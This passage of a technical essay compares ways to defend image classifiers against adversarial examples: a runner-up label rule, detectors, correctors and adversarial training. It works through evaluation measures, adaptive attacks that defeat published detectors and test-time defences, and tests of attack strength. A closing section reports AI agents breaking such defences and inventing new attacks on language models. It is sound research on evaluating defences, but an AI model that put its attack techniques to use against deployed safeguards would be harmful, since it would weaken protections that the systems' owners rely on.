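The runner-up rule also changes labels near the boundary, but it always gives the same label for the same image, so a label-query attack can run on it unchanged.

In the three-class example with a swap at margins below 1, the returned label is right only for perturbations from 0 to 0.5 and from 1 to 1.5. If HopSkipJump's binary search starts at 3.6, it tries 1.8 (wrong), 0.9 (wrong) and 0.45 (right), then converges to 0.5. If it starts at 2.5, it first tries 1.25, where the swap restores the right label, and converges to 1.5.

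Without the defence, the boundary is at 1, so an unlucky start makes the attacker's perturbation 50% larger and a lucky one makes it 50% smaller. Both searches succeed, and the attacker can try several starting pictures and keep the best result.

The attack is even easier with score queries. L falls from 2 towards 1 exactly as it would without the defence. If the service swaps the top two probabilities along with the label, L then jumps to about −1 and the attack succeeds. If the service swaps only the label, the attacker always sees the true L and can tell when the trigger has fired, because the label no longer matches the highest probability.

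## How should the simple rule be compared with detection and correction methods?

The published figures for detectors, correctors and robust classifiers mostly measure different things, so a defence can score 99% on one measure and close to zero on another. Papers on detectors usually report the share of adversarial images that the detector flags and the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Papers on correctors report how many true labels the method recovers, often from images that the experimenters already know are adversarial. Papers on robust classifiers report accuracy on all the test images under attack, including those the network got wrong before the attack.

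### One set of results in three measures

Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 clean test images, and a minimum-size attack fools it on all 900. The runner-up is the true class for 891 of them. A detector flags 882 of the 900 adversarial images, including the nine whose runner-up is wrong. It also flags 50 of the 1,000 clean images. The network had classified 45 of those correctly, so swapping in the runner-up makes those answers wrong, and we can assume it corrects none of the other five.

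Finally, suppose an adaptive attack on the whole system, with a budget of 8/255, finds an error for all but nine of the 1,000 images.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 882 of 900 adversarial images | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 50 of 1,000 clean images | 5% |
| Recovery rate with a perfect trigger | 891 of 900 adversarial images | 99% |
| Recovery rate with this detector | 873 of 900 adversarial images | 97% |
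| Accuracy on clean images | 855 of 1,000 images | 85.5% |
| Accuracy under the original attack | 873 of 1,000 images | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 9 of 1,000 images | 0.9% |

Detection and recovery rates are measured on one altered picture per original, which the attacker made to fool the undefended network. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier is right on every picture within the budget. Even a 100% recovery rate therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum robust accuracy.

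The 87.3% figure should look suspicious because the system makes fewer errors under the original attack (127) than on clean images (145). An attacker would cause more errors by sending the original images unchanged.

A system that refuses to classify flagged images needs a different measure. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts an image as a success if the system labels the original correctly and either refuses or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Refusing the original counts as an error, since otherwise a system could score 100% by refusing everything. Few detector papers report this figure, so Tramèr estimates a lower limit from the rates they do report:

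success rate ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate + clean error rate)

In the example, this gives 1 − (0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10), or 83%. Counting the images directly gives a higher figure, at least 83.7%, because the formula counts the five flagged errors twice and applies the 2% miss rate to all 1,000 images. Both calculations assume that the attack in the experiment is the worst possible one, so the figures could be far too high if a stronger attack exists.

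A detector's AUROC can't be converted in this way, because it averages over all thresholds. Suppose one detector separates 90% of adversarial images perfectly from clean ones and gives the other 10% the same scores as clean images. A second detector separates 90% of clean images perfectly and gives the other 10% the same scores as adversarial images. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the defender can accept false alarms on only 1% of clean images, the first detector catches about 90% of attacks and the second catches 10%.

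### What a strong detection claim implies

Refusing to label a picture seems much easier than finding its true class. Tramèr proved that, apart from computing time and a factor of two in the budget, the two tasks are equally hard. Suppose a system with a detector succeeds, in the sense above, on some share of images at a budget of e. We can then build a classifier that never refuses and is right on at least the same share of images under any attack within e/2:

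1. If the original system accepts the picture, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search all the pictures within e/2 of this one for a picture that the system accepts, and return that picture's label. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the original system succeeds on an image x, so it accepts x and correctly labels every image it accepts within e of x. Let x′ be an altered version at most e/2 from x. If the system accepts x′, its label is therefore correct. If the system refuses x′, the search will find an accepted image, because x itself is accepted and is within e/2 of x′. Any image the search finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from x, so the system labels it correctly.

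Error-correcting codes have the same property: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

The search may be far too slow to run, because the pictures a neural network accepts can form a very complicated region, so the theorem is useful mainly for checking whether a claim is plausible. Researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust by spending more computing time on each picture, and there is evidence that the shortage of training data matters more. The construction needs no additional data, so any gain in robustness would come from computing time alone. For example, a detector with a 90% success rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best one trained without extra data had about 79%.

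Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any that existed. The claim for one CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 implied at least 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. The good results reported for an MNIST detector were at a budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

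The noise test by Roth and colleagues was one of the two that passed. Its results implied at least 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, which was plausible because 79% had already been achieved. But the attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* defeated the noise test, so a plausible claim can still be wrong.

The theorem also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust at e/2, a detector can refuse any image within e/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. The resulting system is robust at e, but it also refuses some clean images near the boundary. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separate system with a detector had a guaranteed success rate of 37% at 8/255.

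A robust detector would not make the runner-up rule robust. The classifier in Tramèr's proof gives a flagged picture the label of a nearby picture that the system accepts. It does not use the flagged picture's own scores, so the proof would hold even if they ranked the true class 500th.

We can compare a correction method's claimed robustness with that of an adversarially trained network without any conversion. If a system returns the true label for 90% of all test images under every attack within 8/255, it is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, however it arrives at the label.

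### A fair test

A fair test would run every method on the same network, with the same images, perturbation budgets and trigger. It would start from all the test images and also report results for those the network first classified correctly, so that recovery rates and robust accuracy come from the same experiment. It would include at least these systems:

| System | Response to a flagged image | Why include it |
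|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | none | shows whether a defence helps at all |
| Runner-up rule, perfect trigger | swaps only when the network has been fooled | shows how often the true class is second |
| Runner-up rule, real trigger | swaps | adds missed attacks and false alarms |
| Refusal, same trigger | gives no label | shows whether returning a label is worth the risk |
| Corrector, same trigger | returns the corrector's label | shows what the extra computation gains |
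| Adversarially trained network | has no trigger | shows what training can achieve instead |

The runner-up rule needs almost no extra work once the experiment has saved the logits, yet the re-attack papers discussed earlier left it out.

The adversarially trained network is the hardest to match fairly, because it has different weights and often much more training data. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, listed these CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 as of April 2026:

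| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, best robust version | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Best network of any size | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The comparison between the two WideResNet-28-10 networks is the fairest, although the robust one also trained on 20 million synthetic images. The robust network's clean accuracy is 2.6 percentage points lower, and its robust accuracy is nearly 68 points higher. The best network overall is much larger and trained on 300 million synthetic images. Classification is much harder with 100 classes, and the best network on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

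A defence could also be added to an adversarially trained network, and should then be compared with that network alone. For example, MeanSparse removes small variations from a network's internal features. Adding it to the best CIFAR-10 network appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack better suited to MeanSparse reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network alone.

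The comparison should include minimum-size, fixed-budget and targeted attacks, and report their settings and final perturbation sizes. Naming the attack isn't enough, as the conflicting results for DeepFool and BIM showed. Each defence should also be tested with an adaptive attack on the complete system, including the trigger. Adversarial images made for one system are easy to try on all the others, and robust accuracy should count the worst result for each original image.

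### Beating, matching or losing to the runner-up

Overall recovery rates can hide what a corrector does. Suppose 1,000 images have fooled the network, and it ranks the true class second for 750 of them.

| Method | Recovered when true class is second | Recovered when it is third or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up rule | 750 of 750 | 0 of 250 | 75% |
| Corrector A | 740 of 750 | 60 of 250 | 80% |
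| Corrector B | 600 of 750 | 200 of 250 | 80% |

Corrector A mostly finds labels that the runner-up rule would also return. Corrector B recovers most of the images on which the rule must fail, but gets 150 images wrong that the rule gets right. A defender who could tell when to use each could recover up to 950 images by combining corrector B with the runner-up rule. Corrector B is therefore the more interesting method, although both correctors recover the same number of images in total.

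If a complex method beats the rule on images whose true class is third or lower, it is using information beyond the top two places. That is a real advantage if it survives an adaptive attack. If such an attack reduces the accuracy of both systems to near zero, the advantage exists only against attackers who don't adapt. Some users might still want the complex method, for example to clean up a collection of old adversarial images, but it wouldn't be reliable for security.

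If the simple rule and a more complex method perform equally well, the simple rule is usually the better choice because it takes less computing time and has fewer settings to tune. But equal performance on minimum-size attacks alone is weak evidence of how the complex method would perform on other attacks, because minimum-size attacks usually leave the true class ranked second.

If the complex method loses, the perfect-trigger result helps show why. A loss with a perfect trigger means that the corrector replaces right answers that were already in the ranking. If the method wins with a perfect trigger but loses as a complete system, its trigger is probably worse, or it handles false alarms badly. It could also lose with a perfect trigger but win as a complete system if its corrector often keeps the original label on falsely flagged images.

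Small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Since the methods run on the same images, compare them on the images that only one method gets right. If there are 20 such images and one method is right on 14 of them, two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so I wouldn't recommend a slower method on that evidence.

### Was the attack strong enough?

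Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack might find more errors. The history of detectors gives good reason to worry about this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with no, partial or full knowledge of the detector.

Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their developers had believed, even against attacks that did not take the detector into account. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all ten. Against these attackers, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

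One defence trained the network to put adversarial images in an extra class. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of C&W images made without accounting for the defence. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. This resembles the invented example, where a 98% detection rate goes with almost no robustness.

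For a separate detector, they combined the detector and the network into one set of scores. The combined classifier keeps the network's logits and adds an extra class with the score

(d + 1) × highest logit

where d is the detector's output, positive when it flags the picture. If the highest logit is positive, the extra class comes first exactly when the detector fires. An ordinary C&W attack aimed at any other class then has to fool the network and avoid the detector at once. An attacker could use the same scores against a triggered runner-up rule to look for wrong labels that the trigger misses.

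### Defences that run an optimisation on each picture

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, examined nine defences that adjust the image or the network each time they classify an image. All nine were less robust than originally reported, and four weakened the network they were protecting. The defences took between 2 and 518 times as long to run as the network alone.

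One of the nine was hedge defence, which attacks all the classes at once. Croce and colleagues attacked a version of it that took 5 steps instead of 20, averaging the gradients over its random starting points, and then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the full defence. They did this for three adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Robust accuracy without hedge defence | With it, attack made on the network alone | With it, adaptive attack included |
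|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Middle | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Weakest | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

The apparent gains of 3 to 9 points almost disappeared, and the strongest network lost 2 points. Some of the original results also had a simpler problem. AutoAttack returns the unaltered picture if it fails to fool the network, so many of the "attacked" pictures passed to hedge defence were probably clean. Croce and colleagues recommend giving the defence the failed adversarial pictures instead, because these may be so close to the decision boundary that the defence itself pushes them across it.

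This matters even more for the runner-up rule with a margin trigger, which causes errors just before the decision boundary. An experiment that discards failed attacks, or replaces them with the original images, will miss these errors.

Another of the nine defences changes the image to make the network more confident in the label it already gives. Its developers reported 79.2% robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% under a label-query attack, both with and without the defence.

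The RobustBench leaderboard normally excludes defences of this kind, along with randomised ones, because standard attacks can fail on them even when they are not robust. It would presumably also exclude a runner-up rule triggered by A2D, which attacks every incoming picture and counts the steps the attack takes.

### Testing the attack itself

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed checking an attack by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. Their binarization test works like this:

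1. Take a clean picture and generate random altered versions, some well within the budget and at least one exactly at its limit.
2. Keep the network except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to give the clean picture and the inner versions one label and the versions at the limit another.
3. Run the attack on this two-class network. An adversarial example must exist, because the versions at the limit are within the budget.
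4. Try about as many random pictures as the attack used. If they succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for many pictures and required the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. For a system with a detector, they planted only pictures that the detector accepts. They also ran an inverted test, in which the attack had to find a picture that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

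The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the planted-example test, including those used to evaluate Verma and Swami's codewords and Roth and colleagues' noise test. For another defence, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The developers had left part of the network free to change during the attack. Correcting this and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the rate to 100%, and the same changes cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

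Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. One of the two attacks that passed pushed pictures away from the network's predicted label even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this problem because the two-class network labels every picture correctly before the attack.

The runner-up rule would need a modified test with at least three classes, because with only two, the swap just reverses the answer and the true class cannot fall to third place.

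### AI systems that break defences

Adaptive attacks take expert work, which is one reason many papers include only weak ones. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can do this work. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images. It breaks a defence if the defence's accuracy on these versions is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

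In the version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. Much better models now exist, so current agents can probably break more.

In an earlier test, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and a multi-step attack on 11. Most failures therefore came from difficult code or from operations without useful gradients. The runner-up rule adds only a few lines of code after the logits, so it would probably be one of the easier defences for an agent to break, unless its trigger was complicated.

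In the earlier version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed and tested attacks on language models, and some of these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods.
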